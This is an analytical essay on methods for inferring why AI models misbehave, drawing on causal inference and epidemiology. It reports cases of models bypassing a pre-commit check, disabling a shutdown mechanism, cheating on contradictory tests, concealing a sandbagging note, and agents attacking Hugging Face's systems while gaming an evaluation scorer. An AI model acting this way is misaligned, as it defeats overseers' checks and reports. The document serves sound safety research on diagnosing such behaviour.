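The email's recipient affected disclosure more than any of the reasons in the table. The files contained the same surveillance each time, but the model disclosed it in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a company considering a takeover, compared with 29% to a reporter, 23% to a licensing regulator and 11% to landlords. Singh and Kroiz infer that the model was mainly protecting recipients who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. When they later asked the model to choose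 between this explanation and one about holding the company to account, it chose protection in all 70 runs.

The figure for reporters is good evidence against a general urge to expose the company. The rest of the pattern is more ambiguous than Singh and Kroiz suggest. Directors have money at stake, but they also have more power to stop the surveillance than anyone else on the list, so the 88% fits accountability as well as protection. A letter to a landlord is an odd place for a warning about human rights, whatever the writer cares about. Changing the recipient changes what they could lose, what they could do about the problem, and what would be normal to write to them.

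### When one cause hides another

The country had a more puzzling effect. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered whistleblowing only from 65% to 59%, which could easily be chance. Singh and Kroiz then tried the move in versions from which they had already removed several other motives. Some of these versions still contained a cue that the company was misrepresenting itself, and others did not:

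| | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 18% | 13% |
| Without the cue | 19% | 3% |

Removing the cue alone made no real difference to the whistleblowing, and changing the country alone made little, but doing both almost ended it. A researcher who tested one factor at a time would have concluded that neither mattered.

The pies of the sufficient-component cause model explain how this can happen. Suppose that one pie contains the cue about misrepresentation and another contains Myanmar, perhaps because the AI model has learned about persecution there. Either pie, when complete, leads to whistleblowing. If we only remove the cue or only change the country, the other pie is still complete. If we do both, the only complete pies left are the few that contain neither. In the original version of the task, the ethical content completed many other pies, so the country seemed to matter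 even less.

The usual test for a cause in one case is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails in a run where both pies were complete. The whistleblowing would have happened without the cue and also without Myanmar, so the test would wrongly rule out both. An investigator therefore has to remove possible causes in combination. Each added factor doubles the number of combinations, so six possible motives require 64 versions of the task.

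The figures also contain a hint about what else was in the pies. Without the cue or Myanmar, the rate was 3%. The cue raised it to 13%, so the pie with the cue was complete in about 10% of the runs that remained. By the same calculation, the pie with Myanmar was complete in about 16%. If these were independent, then with both present the rate should be

$$1 - 0.97 \times 0.90 \times 0.84 \approx 27\%.$$

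The actual rate was 18%, about what we would expect if the two pies were usually complete in the same runs. They may have shared a slice that was present in only some runs, such as the model concluding that disclosure was part of its job. Singh and Kroiz call such conditions enabling factors, because they affect whether the model acts on a concern it already has. But with only about a hundred runs of each version, chance could explain the gap between 18% and 27%.

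Causes don't always combine like this. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct many short dilemmas in which it could keep a goal only by doing something harmful. The goal's importance and the harm's severity had additive effects on the log-odds of choosing harm, so a more important goal multiplied the odds by the same factor however severe the harm was. Together the two explained over half of the variation across dilemmas the researchers held back for testing.

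If the effect of the country were additive in this sense, its odds ratio would be the same in every version of the funding task. It is about 1.3 in the original, 1.5 in the reduced version with the cue, and 7.6 in the reduced version without it, though the last figure is imprecise because it depends on very few whistleblowing runs. The dilemmas had two options and a one-word answer. The funding task is more like a real incident because it gave the model a folder of documents with many reasons in it, which may also be why interactions appear there and not in the dilemmas.

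### The blocked commit

Another case from *Model Incrimination* is closer to our coding model. The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to make small improvements to a software library, including adding a check for type errors that runs automatically before every commit. The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the model's own commit. To finish the task properly, the model had to fix them all. In 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead, which broke its instructions. It often remarked in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

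The researchers hypothesized that the model was lazy, meaning that it was disposed to choose whatever takes less effort. If so, it should take the shortcut less often when there is less work to avoid. They reduced the number of errors, and the shortcut rate fell smoothly, as predicted.

The same result would fit a model that thought it was not supposed to fix the errors. A careful engineer might hesitate to change a hundred unrelated files as part of a small task, but would be less reluctant to change three. To test this, the researchers described the situation to the model and asked what someone ought to do. It never recommended leaving the errors alone. That is fairly strong evidence against a misunderstanding, although models don't always do what they recommend. In the funding case, Kimi K2.5 said it would blow the whistle in 78% of runs when the researchers stopped it partway and asked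 what it would do, but it did so in only 65% of runs when they let it carry on.

So the model probably avoided the work because it took effort. This does not establish that it knew the user would object. The researchers reasoned that a model that knew this would try to hide the shortcut, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would reveal the shortcut. The model did not choose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after doing the work properly.

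How much the absence of a cover-up tells us depends on how likely a cover-up was if the model did know. Suppose we start with a 30% probability that it knew, and that a model that did not know would never cover anything up. If a model that knew would cover up 80% of the time, finding no cover-up lowers our estimate to about 8%. If it would do so only 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 28%. The researchers could not tell which figure was closer to the truth. Even if the model knew, it may have suspected a test, not understood that the choice of review gave it a chance to hide something, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to conceal one. The researchers accept that the model was lazy and leave open whether it knew, and both judgements seem right.

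### The shutdown case

The clearest result in model forensics comes from Rajamanoharan and Nanda's shutdown case, in which models solving mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism. They might have done so to preserve themselves, or because they did not know which instruction to follow first. They stopped disabling it once the prompt stated that the shutdown instruction took priority. A model determined to keep running should have resisted at least some of the time, however clear the instruction was.

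This is good evidence that no strong drive for self-preservation was at work, but weaker evidence that the models had been confused, because the added sentence both removed an ambiguity and gave the models a stronger reason to comply. A model that correctly interpreted its users' wishes but had a mild preference for continuing might take advantage of a vague instruction and obey a clear one.

Something like this happens with coding models. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, much as in *ImpossibleBench*. Five of the models cheated to pass that test. When the researchers added a sentence stating whether the test or the specification had priority, no model cheated. They ran this condition after the main experiment, when they already knew how often the models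 cheated, but a drop to zero is clear enough that preregistration matters little.

The models that cheated understood what they were doing, although this result alone might suggest that they were confused. Ozer and Nti had two language models, one of which had itself cheated, read the reasoning behind the 467 cases of cheating. In 97% of them, the model had recognised the conflict between the test and the specification, and in 35% it had considered whether anyone would catch it. At most, the models were uncertain whether what they were doing was allowed, and some seem to have suspected that it wasn't. By contrast, the two Claude models in the study reported the conflict to the user in 238 of 240 runs without the extra sentence.

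A better way to look for self-preservation would be to hold permission fixed and change what the model stands to gain. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for agents, compares two versions of a task in which the agent has permission to take a certain action, but the action helps with the task in only one version. In the shutdown case, researchers could leave the instructions vague and compare a shutdown before the last problem with one after the model has finished them all. A model whose only goal is to complete the problems has no reason to prevent the later shutdown.

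### What did the counterfactual change?

Singh and Kroiz regard such counterfactual changes as by far their most effective method of testing a hypothesis, but they also raise its main difficulty, which is determining what a counterfactual changed. The researcher edits a file, but the model's response depends on how it interprets the edited file.

The ethical counterfactual in the funding case, for example, replaced surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles. When Singh and Kroiz had the model explain its changes to the email, the explanations no longer mentioned human rights, and the share giving any ethical reason fell from 84% to 26%. The edit therefore left some of the ethical motive in place, so the drop from 65% to 35% would understate that motive's effect. But tracking vehicles is also less likely to break the law or ruin an investor's reputation, so the edit probably weakened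 the legal and reputational motives too, which would make the drop overstate the effect. We can't tell which error was bigger.

Singh and Kroiz also tried a variant of the task in which the surveillance helped the government relocate people to make room for infrastructure. A vague statement that the company's work was fully lawful reduced whistleblowing from 62% to 33%. A more specific statement citing the relevant laws reduced it only to 46%. If both statements changed only the model's belief about legality, the one that cited laws should have had at least as much effect. Singh and Kroiz do not know why it had less.

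Sometimes an investigator can directly measure a side effect of an experimental change. In another of their cases, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted to making an evaluation too easy, so that nobody could accurately assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a developer. One explanation is that R1 concealed it to stay consistent with its earlier self. But changing the source might also have changed how much R1 believed the note, so the researchers checked how often its reasoning expressed doubt. The rate was 12.2% with the copy's note and 16.6% with the developer's, a difference far too small to explain the gap in concealment.

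In a check of whether R1 understood the question, the earlier copy had made the evaluation easy just for fun. R1 concealed this in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood that the note was something it should report.

A change can also affect whether the model ever faces the choice. Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate of harmful actions into two factors, the probability that the model reaches a decision at all and the probability that the decision is harmful:

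$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{decides}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{decides}).$$

When the model acted as an agent, the rate of harm was low mostly because of runs in which it never reached a decision, and much less because of refusals. If an edit makes a document harder to find, the misbehaviour will become rarer, and a researcher who looks only at the overall rate may mistake this for a change in motive.

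The best protection is to remove the same motive in several ways that do not share a side effect. If versions with vehicles, a different country and a different product all led to the same conclusion about ethics, three unrelated side effects would be unlikely to be responsible. This takes many more runs and is possible only when the investigator can rerun the situation.

### The Hugging Face incident

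In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been in contact with each other for days, and the target was another company's live system, so nobody could restore the starting conditions and rerun the incident with one detail changed.

The best account of why the agents carried out the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with access to over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The investigators judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked,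 rather than stealing answer keys.

The most persuasive evidence is that the agents already had the answers. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a piece of text as proof that it had broken into a program. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce this text for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly because of mistakes in the benchmark. The attack grew out of their joint efforts to get past the check they imagined.

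This is a little like the experiment with the mice, in which an animal that had drunk its fill of a flavour had no reason to press a lever for more. The agents already had the answers, so they had no reason to attack a company to steal them, but they carried on. Here circumstances, rather than an experimenter, had removed the value of stealing the answers.

METR's evidence still has gaps that reruns might have filled. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of them, and their data did not include all of the activity. Roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained small falsifications. The agents under investigation also expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they had a reason to care what was in them.

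A single motive may not fit all 700 agents, either. Some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others, which we would not expect of an agent that cared only about its own score. The word "primarily" allows for such cases, but it means that the finding describes the group. To establish any one agent's motive, the investigators would have to return to that agent's messages and reasoning.

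METR's finding concerns motive only in the narrow sense of the reason for one attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to also ask whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances, and whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour. Investigators could answer the first question by putting the same models into new situations. The second is a question of general causation, and someone would have to train copies of the model with and without the suspected runs to answer it.

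## Can a goal that nobody observes be treated as a mediator?

Suppose that OpenAI trained such copies and found that the suspected runs make attacks like the one on Hugging Face more common. It would still not know whether the runs do this by giving agents a goal. Epidemiologists and social scientists use **mediation analysis** to study whether a cause produces its effect through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, which they normally have to measure. A goal is hidden, so we need to know how much of the method still works without that measurement.

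### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take the coding model again. Let $A$ be 1 if the company rewards a model for passing visible tests and 0 if it uses a different reward. Let $M$ be 1 if the model ends up with the goal of passing tests, and let $Y$ be 1 if it edits the tests in some standard task. Write $M_1$ and $M_0$ for whether the model would have the goal with and without the exposure, and $Y_{a,m}$ for what it would do if its exposure were $a$ and its goal $m$. The **total effect** is the average difference the exposure makes, by whatever route:

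$$TE = E[Y_{1,M_1}] - E[Y_{0,M_0}].$$

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a reissue of a paper from 2001, separates the routes by imagining that the exposure changes while the mediator stays as it was, or the reverse. The **natural direct effect** is what the exposure would do if every model kept the goal, or lack of one, that it would have had without the exposure:

$$NDE = E[Y_{1,M_0}] - E[Y_{0,M_0}].$$

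The **natural indirect effect** is what changes when only the mediator responds to the exposure. In the form that Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021) use in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, it is

$$NIE = E[Y_{1,M_1}] - E[Y_{1,M_0}],$$

and the two effects add up to the total. Pearl's own indirect effect starts from the unexposed state instead, as $E[Y_{0,M_1}] - E[Y_{0,M_0}]$. The two forms can differ when the exposure and the mediator interact. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment cures this patient, but it does nothing without the aspirin, and the aspirin does nothing without the treatment. By Pearl's definitions, both the direct and the indirect effect are zero. The other form credits the whole cure to the aspirin. Something similar could happen in the coding model if the goal of passing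 tests led to editing only in models that had also learned from the same training how test files work.

The two routes can also work against each other. Doctors once suspected a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis, but the pill also prevented pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. The pill's total effect depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant, while its direct effect should be much the same everywhere. A company may want to separate the routes for a similar reason, to learn how much test editing would remain if it kept the reward but stopped it from producing the goal.

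### If someone could measure the goal

Suppose for a moment that an instrument could read a model's goal without error. Under certain assumptions, the company could then calculate both effects from ordinary data:

$$NDE = \sum_m \big(E[Y \mid A{=}1, m] - E[Y \mid A{=}0, m]\big)\,P(m \mid A{=}0),$$

$$NIE = \sum_m E[Y \mid A{=}1, m]\,\big(P(m \mid A{=}1) - P(m \mid A{=}0)\big).$$

The first formula compares exposed and unexposed models that have the same goal. The second takes the exposed models' rate of editing at each value of the goal and multiplies it by the change in how common that value is. The assumptions are these:

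- **No confounding of the exposure.** Nothing may affect both the reward a model received and its goal or behaviour. The company can ensure this by assigning rewards at random.
- **No confounding of the mediator.** Nothing may affect both the goal and the behaviour. Random assignment of the reward does not help here. More capable models, for example, might be more likely both to acquire the goal and to find the test files.
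- **Cross-world independence.** What a model would do under one reward, with a given goal, must be independent of the goal it would have had under the other reward. This usually fails if the training changes some third thing, such as skill at finding shortcuts, that affects both goal and behaviour.
- **Positivity.** Each group must contain some models with the goal and some without it.
- **Consistency.** The exposure and the goal must each be specific enough to have one effect, the condition that obesity may fail.
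- **Accurate measurement.** *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* lists the absence of measurement error, particularly in the mediator, among the assumptions that all the methods it compares share.

Pearl explains that an ordinary randomised trial generally cannot provide the natural direct effect. In his example, researchers would need to know how much aspirin each treated patient would have taken without the treatment, and they cannot put one patient in both groups. Copying models partly removes this obstacle, because a company can train one copy with the exposure and another without it, then compare their goals. Random variation between the training runs could still make the copies differ.

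Even an accurate measurement of the goal would not show what role it plays. According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024), statistics generally cannot distinguish a mediator from a confounder, an effect modifier or a common result of the exposure and the outcome, so researchers have to specify the role beforehand from their knowledge of the subject. The goal's role can change with the research question, as it does for social support. Social support modifies the link between depressive symptoms and suicidality, but it is the mediator when a programme increases it to reduce loneliness among older people.

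### Two worlds with the same results

Suppose the company no longer has the instrument. It trains 1,000 models with the suspect reward and 1,000 with the other, each in a separate run, and records only whether each model edits the tests.

In World 1, 60% of the exposed models and 10% of the unexposed ones acquire the goal. Half of the models with the goal edit the tests because of it, and no model without the goal edits them. In World 2, no model has any such goal. The training acts on behaviour directly, perhaps through habit, and 30% of the exposed models and 5% of the unexposed ones edit the tests.

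| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed models with the goal | 600 | 0 |
| Unexposed models with the goal | 100 | 0 |
| Exposed models that edit tests | 300 | 300 |
| Unexposed models that edit tests | 50 | 50 |
| Total effect | 25 points | 25 points |
| Natural direct effect | 0 | 25 points |
| Natural indirect effect | 25 points | 0 |

The formula gives an indirect effect of $0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.1) = 0.25$ in World 1, because only models with the goal contribute. In both worlds the exposed models edit six times as often as the unexposed ones, and the company would be right to say that the reward causes editing. But the rows that the company can fill in are identical in both worlds, so it cannot tell which world it is in. Training a million models of each kind would make the percentages more precise but would not help it tell the worlds apart.

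If the company discards the 300 exposed models that edited the tests, 300 of the remaining 700 still have the goal in World 1 but have not acted on it yet. In World 2, none of the remaining models have it.

### A second behaviour

The company can learn more by recording another outcome. Suppose it also checks whether each model misreports its work to the user, and that the rates are again 30% and 5%. In World 1, the same goal drives both behaviours. A model with the goal does each of them half the time, and whether it does one has no bearing on whether it does the other. Both then occur together in

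$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 15\%$$

of the exposed models. In World 2, if the training acts on each behaviour separately, the figure is only $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%$. The contrast is sharper among the unexposed models, at 2.5% against 0.25%, although both figures are small.

So several outcomes together can reveal a common cause that one outcome cannot. But this takes many training runs, because all rollouts of one model share whatever goal it has. The company would need about a hundred exposed models to have a good chance of detecting the excess among them alone.

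But the common cause need not be a goal. In World 3, the reward makes models more likely to believe that they are being tested. This belief is present in 60% of the exposed models and 10% of the unexposed ones. Models that hold it play along with what looks like a game, and show each of the two behaviours half the time. Each behaviour therefore appears in 30% of the exposed models and 5% of the unexposed ones, and both occur together in 15% of the exposed models. Every figure matches World 1 because the calculation is the same, except that $M$ now stands for the belief instead of the goal. The belief now mediates the 25-point difference, and the indirect effect through the goal is zero. Measuring a third or fourth behaviour would not separate the two worlds either, so long as the goal and the belief had the same effect on it. Behaviours that occur together may also not share one underlying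 construct at all.

Differences in the exposure can produce the same pattern without any shared state inside the models. For example, the company might have rewarded 60% of its exposed models on tasks with many faulty tests and the rest on tasks with none. If only the first group misbehaved, and each behaviour appeared independently in half of that group, the two would again appear together in 15% of the exposed models. The company can rule this out by making the training as uniform as possible, which is much easier than ruling out suspicion.

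Epidemiologists have tested a proposed hidden common cause without measuring it. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might lead people both to smoke and to get lung cancer, which would explain why smokers got more lung cancer even if smoking didn't cause it. *Causation, mediation and explanation* describes this hypothesis as effectively refuted by the rapid rise in lung cancer over time, which a population's genes could hardly have caused. To separate World 1 from World 3, the company similarly needs a situation where the goal and the belief would lead to different behaviour, such as one where passing the tests achieves nothing but the signs of a test are as strong as before.

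### What a poor measurement does

The company might use an imperfect sign of the goal, such as the model's answers to questions about its aims. Suppose that it is in World 1 and that the sign is right for three-quarters of the models with the goal and three-quarters of those without. The sign is then positive for 55% of the exposed models and 30% of the unexposed. Among the exposed, 40.9% of models with a positive sign edit tests, against 16.7% of those with a negative one. If the company puts the sign into the formula in place of the goal, it gets an indirect effect of

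$$(0.409 - 0.167) \times (0.55 - 0.30) \approx 0.06.$$

It would conclude that only 6 of the 25 points pass through the goal and 19 do not, when in fact all 25 do.

Epidemiologists know this bias well. In simulations for *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, random error in measuring the mediator led to underestimates of the mediated effect, while random error in measuring the exposure led to overestimates. Error in the exposure should not arise for a company that chose the rewards itself, but it might for an outsider who has to guess how a model was trained. *Causation, mediation and explanation* also counts picking the wrong variable as misclassification. A company that measured perfectly whether its models had the goal of passing tests would still get the mediated effect wrong if their actual goal was to get reward.

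When the errors depend on the outcome, the bias can instead inflate the indirect effect. Suppose that in World 2 an automated judge labels a model as having the goal whenever the transcripts show it editing tests. The sign is positive for 30% of the exposed models and 5% of the unexposed, and every model with a positive sign edits. The formula gives an indirect effect of $1 \times (0.30 - 0.05)$, or 25 points, through a goal that does not exist. The judge has repeated the earlier mistake of inferring the goal from the edits it is meant to explain, and this mistake can't be detected from the formula's result.

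Researchers who suspect an error in their data can recalculate their results for different sizes of error. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a systematic review, describes a study in which Jackson and colleagues asked how far medical events explained a difference in mortality between users of two types of antipsychotic drug. Their records probably missed some events, so they recalculated the results assuming that the records had caught as many as 75% or as few as 25% of them. For some events, the share of the difference explained by the event grew as the assumed figure fell. Doctors can check a sample of patients' notes to see which figure is realistic. A company could sensibly do the same recalculation for a model's goal, but it would have little reason to prefer 75% to 25%, because nobody has the equivalent of those notes for a goal.

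Ghassami and colleagues found a way to correct the error without knowing its size, using two signs of the mediator. Suppose the second sign comes from someone who reads the model's reasoning on other tasks, and that it is also right three-quarters of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the first. Among the exposed models, test editing is 24.2 percentage points more common when the second sign is positive than when it is negative. A positive first sign is also 24.2 points more common, at 65.9% against 41.7%. If the second sign is related to both only through the goal, each one-point rise in positive first signs corresponds to a one-point rise in test editing. The exposure raises positive first signs from 30% to 55%, so it raises test editing by 25 points through the goal, which is the correct answer.

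The method depends on strong conditions. Any effect of the training on the first sign must run through the goal, and so must any connection between the second sign and the editing. The two signs must not share any cause other than the goal. They must also vary enough to reflect every difference in the goal, a requirement called completeness. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) extends the method to cases where completeness fails, giving a range for the effect instead of a single figure.

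Answers to questions about goals are unlikely to meet the first condition, since the same training could easily change how a model talks about its work. The method measures the effect that passes through whatever the two signs have in common. If suspicion of a test drives both signs, the company will get a precise estimate of 25 points for the effect of suspicion and report it as the effect of a goal. Better measures of the mediator would help only if they can distinguish suspicion from a goal.

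### Behaviour and reward

The goal might become clear if the company looked at more behaviour in more situations. Researchers in **inverse reinforcement learning** have studied a precise version of this idea for over twenty years, in which an observer tries to work out the reward behind an agent's behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when the agent behaves optimally and the observer knows everything it would do. One is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every action is optimal. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the most, but this rule of thumb doesn't prove that the chosen reward is the true one.

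Stronger assumptions can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that choose partly at random, and show that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about future reward. The method seems promising for language models, which also choose partly at random and which researchers can put into many environments, but it requires the observer to know how the agent turns rewards into choices, and the reward to stay the same throughout.

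Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows this. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the agent's good judgement and bad habits. The observer sees only the result, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects them. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. And if a competent planner with reward $R$ fits the behaviour, so does a planner that reliably picks the worst action for the reward $-R$. A model that edits tests may therefore want them to pass and choose its actions well, or want them to fail and always choose the worst action for that goal.

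Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the second explanation is not needlessly complicated, though most people would reject it on those grounds. Reversing both a planner and a reward takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Explanations in which the agent has no real goal are among the simplest, and probably simpler than the one we would consider reasonable. More observations do not necessarily help, because the rival pairs all predict the same behavior. An observer needs what the paper calls normative assumptions, about what counts as roughly rational or which rewards are likely.

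Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about machines that try to learn what humans want, and humans do manage to understand one another. An investigator can reasonably assume that a model which fixes most programs when asked is not a perfectly bad planner. That assumption is much less secure for a single odd action, which could be a mistake caused by the planner or misalignment caused by the reward. The paper's result means that an investigator cannot tell which it is from behaviour without some assumption about how well the model understood what it was doing.

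### What behaviour can still predict

A company may care less about a model's true goal than about what the model will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far observed behaviour can be used to predict this. They assume that the agent has an internal model of the world and takes the decision with the highest utility according to that model. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was trained.

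The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and tries to make patients well. In training, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. All of these patients get well with treatment 1, and half of them do with treatment 0. Suppose the hospital then gives everyone a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

For the 40% who would have had high blood pressure anyway, the training data give the answer. For the other 60%, the AI has never seen what happens when a drug raises their blood pressure, and it could believe anything. The belief least favourable to treatment 1 is that none of them would get well with it and all would with treatment 0. The difference in expected recovery between the treatments would then be

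$$(0.4 + 0) - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4.$$

With the opposite belief, it is $(0.4 + 0.6) - (0.2 + 0) = 0.8$. The AI's preference for treatment 1 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and since this range includes zero, an observer cannot rule out either choice. Without any data the range would be −1 to 1, so the behaviour does provide some information. Bellot and colleagues prove that such limits are tight, so no other analysis of the same observations could narrow them.

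The same arithmetic also shows when prediction becomes possible. If a share $q$ of the patients had high blood pressure in training and responded in the same way, the lower limit would be

$$q - \big(0.5q + (1-q)\big) = 1.5q - 1,$$

which is above zero once $q$ exceeds two-thirds. An observer could then be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1, without knowing anything else about its beliefs. Data from additional environments tighten the limits further, and so can knowledge of the causal structure, for example that nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery. But if the observer knows only that something about the environment will change, and not how, the range goes back to −1 to 1.

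These limits apply when the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, but the coding model's goal is in doubt. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent whose goal is uncertain. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a patient to be well. The lower limits on its preference for each treatment over the other then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the two notions are related, both limits are −1, so past behaviour does not rule out any preference between the treatments.

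A company that suspects a hidden goal can therefore still make some predictions, but it has to assume how closely that goal agreed with the reward in training. They must have agreed to some extent, or the model would not have scored well. The company can try several levels of agreement, see which dangerous actions each one rules out, and report the assumption along with the prediction. If it can do so safely, it can also run the model in the new situation instead of relying on a prediction.

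That last option is weakest for the situation the company cares about most. Suppose a model can always tell a test from real use, and the condition that changes, like the patients' blood pressure, is "this is real". That condition never holds in a test, so $q$ is 0 and the lower limit is −1, however many tests the company runs. A model that mistakes some tests for real use does provide evidence about what it would do in real use, even if it never acquires the goal the company was looking for.

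## Is there one goal behind many behaviours?

People who talk about a model's goal usually assume that one thing in the model leads it to edit tests, misreport its work and perhaps do something worse later. But "goal" might only be a convenient name for behaviours that tend to occur together. In that case, there would be no single cause that a company could remove to stop them all. Psychiatrists have a similar disagreement about mental disorders.

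### Does depression cause its symptoms?

Doctors diagnose major depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms almost every day for two weeks. Two patients may therefore share only one symptom. On the traditional view, depression is a latent condition that causes the symptoms, much as an infection causes a fever and a cough. In their commentary *A network theory of mental disorders*, Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017) point out that psychiatrists share this assumption whether they think of disorders as distinct categories or as matters of degree.

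In the **network theory** of the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues, symptoms cause one another rather than all coming from one underlying disorder. *Perceived Causal Networks* gives the example of someone whose poor sleep takes away their enjoyment of things, which makes them feel worthless, which makes their sleep worse. A loop like this could keep depression going long after the event that set it off. On this view, depression is just the symptoms and the links between them. *A Network Perspective on the Comorbidity of Personality Disorders and Mental Disorders* compares it to the canine family, which consists of wolves, foxes and jackals and does not cause them.

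Critics of the traditional view say that researchers have failed to find consistent causes for most disorders and that most treatments are not specific to one disorder. According to *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, supporters of the network theory justify the causal links between symptoms by saying that they make sense, as when insomnia leads to fatigue. But intuition is not a very reliable guide to causation, and two symptoms with a plausible causal link may also share a common cause.

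The coding model could have a network of this kind. A model that has edited the tests has something to leave out of its report, so the editing might lead to misreporting. At the imaginary company, 30% of the exposed models edited tests, 30% misreported, and 15% did both. Half of the models that edited tests also misreported, compared with about 21% (15 in 70) of those that did not. A shared goal could explain the difference, and so could an effect of editing on misreporting.

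The company can compare these explanations without measuring a goal, by making the test files read-only. If a shared goal drives each behaviour separately, 30% of the models should still misreport. If editing accounts for the whole difference, the figure should fall to about 21%. However, the models might cheat in some other way and then hide that. Both explanations could also be partly right, if a goal leads to the editing and the editing then leads to the misreporting.

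### When a factor is only a summary

Researchers often support the latent view with **factor analysis**, a statistical method that looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, to account for the correlations among many indicators. With a single factor $\eta$, the model for each indicator is

$$X_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how strongly indicator $i$ reflects the factor and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else that affects it. If all the variables are on a standard scale and the errors are independent, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their strengths. Indicators with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.56. When the predicted correlations are close to the observed ones, researchers usually add the indicators into one score and study its causes and effects.

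VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that this last step does not follow. A good fit means only that one factor can summarise how the indicators vary together. The factor itself might have no effects, while each indicator, or whatever underlies it, has its own causes and effects. The paper's main example is social integration. Researchers followed 76,362 participants in the Nurses' Health Study and scored their social integration from how often they attended religious services, whether they took part in community groups, how many close friends they had and whether they were married. The rate of new coronary heart disease in the highest-scoring quarter was 0.79 times the rate in the lowest-scoring quarter.

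When the researchers examined the four indicators of social integration separately, only religious attendance was clearly associated with heart disease, with a ratio of 0.82 for people who went more than once a week. The other ratios were close to 1, so the result for the total score doesn't show that social integration in general protects the heart. Even the association with attendance may be due to confounding. If it is causal, helping people make friends would raise their total score but probably wouldn't prevent much heart disease.

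A misalignment score that averages deception, sabotage and bad advice has the same problem. Two models could have the same score for quite different reasons, and an apparent effect of the score would be an average over those reasons, like the average over versions of an exposure. VanderWeele thinks the reality behind a psychological scale almost always has many dimensions, even for intelligence, where a single underlying factor seems most natural to many people. His logic is more persuasive than his view of how often one factor is an adequate approximation, which researchers can only find out by testing.

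### A test of whether the factor is a cause

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, provide such a test. They call a factor model **structural** if everything that influences the indicators from outside does so through the factor, and if only the factor, not the indicators, affects anything later. This is a strong assumption, and it has consequences that researchers can check without observing the factor. Suppose that $Z$ is 1 for people who receive some treatment and 0 for the rest. If the treatment reaches two indicators only through the factor, then

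$$\frac{E[X_1 \mid Z{=}1]-E[X_1 \mid Z{=}0]}{\lambda_1} = E[\eta \mid Z{=}1]-E[\eta \mid Z{=}0] = \frac{E[X_2 \mid Z{=}1]-E[X_2 \mid Z{=}0]}{\lambda_2}.$$

So the indicators must change in proportion to their strengths. If the first has a strength of 0.8 and the second 0.4, a treatment that raises the first by 0.2 must raise the second by 0.1. If a treatment changes only one of them, the structural model is wrong, even if a single factor fits the correlations well.

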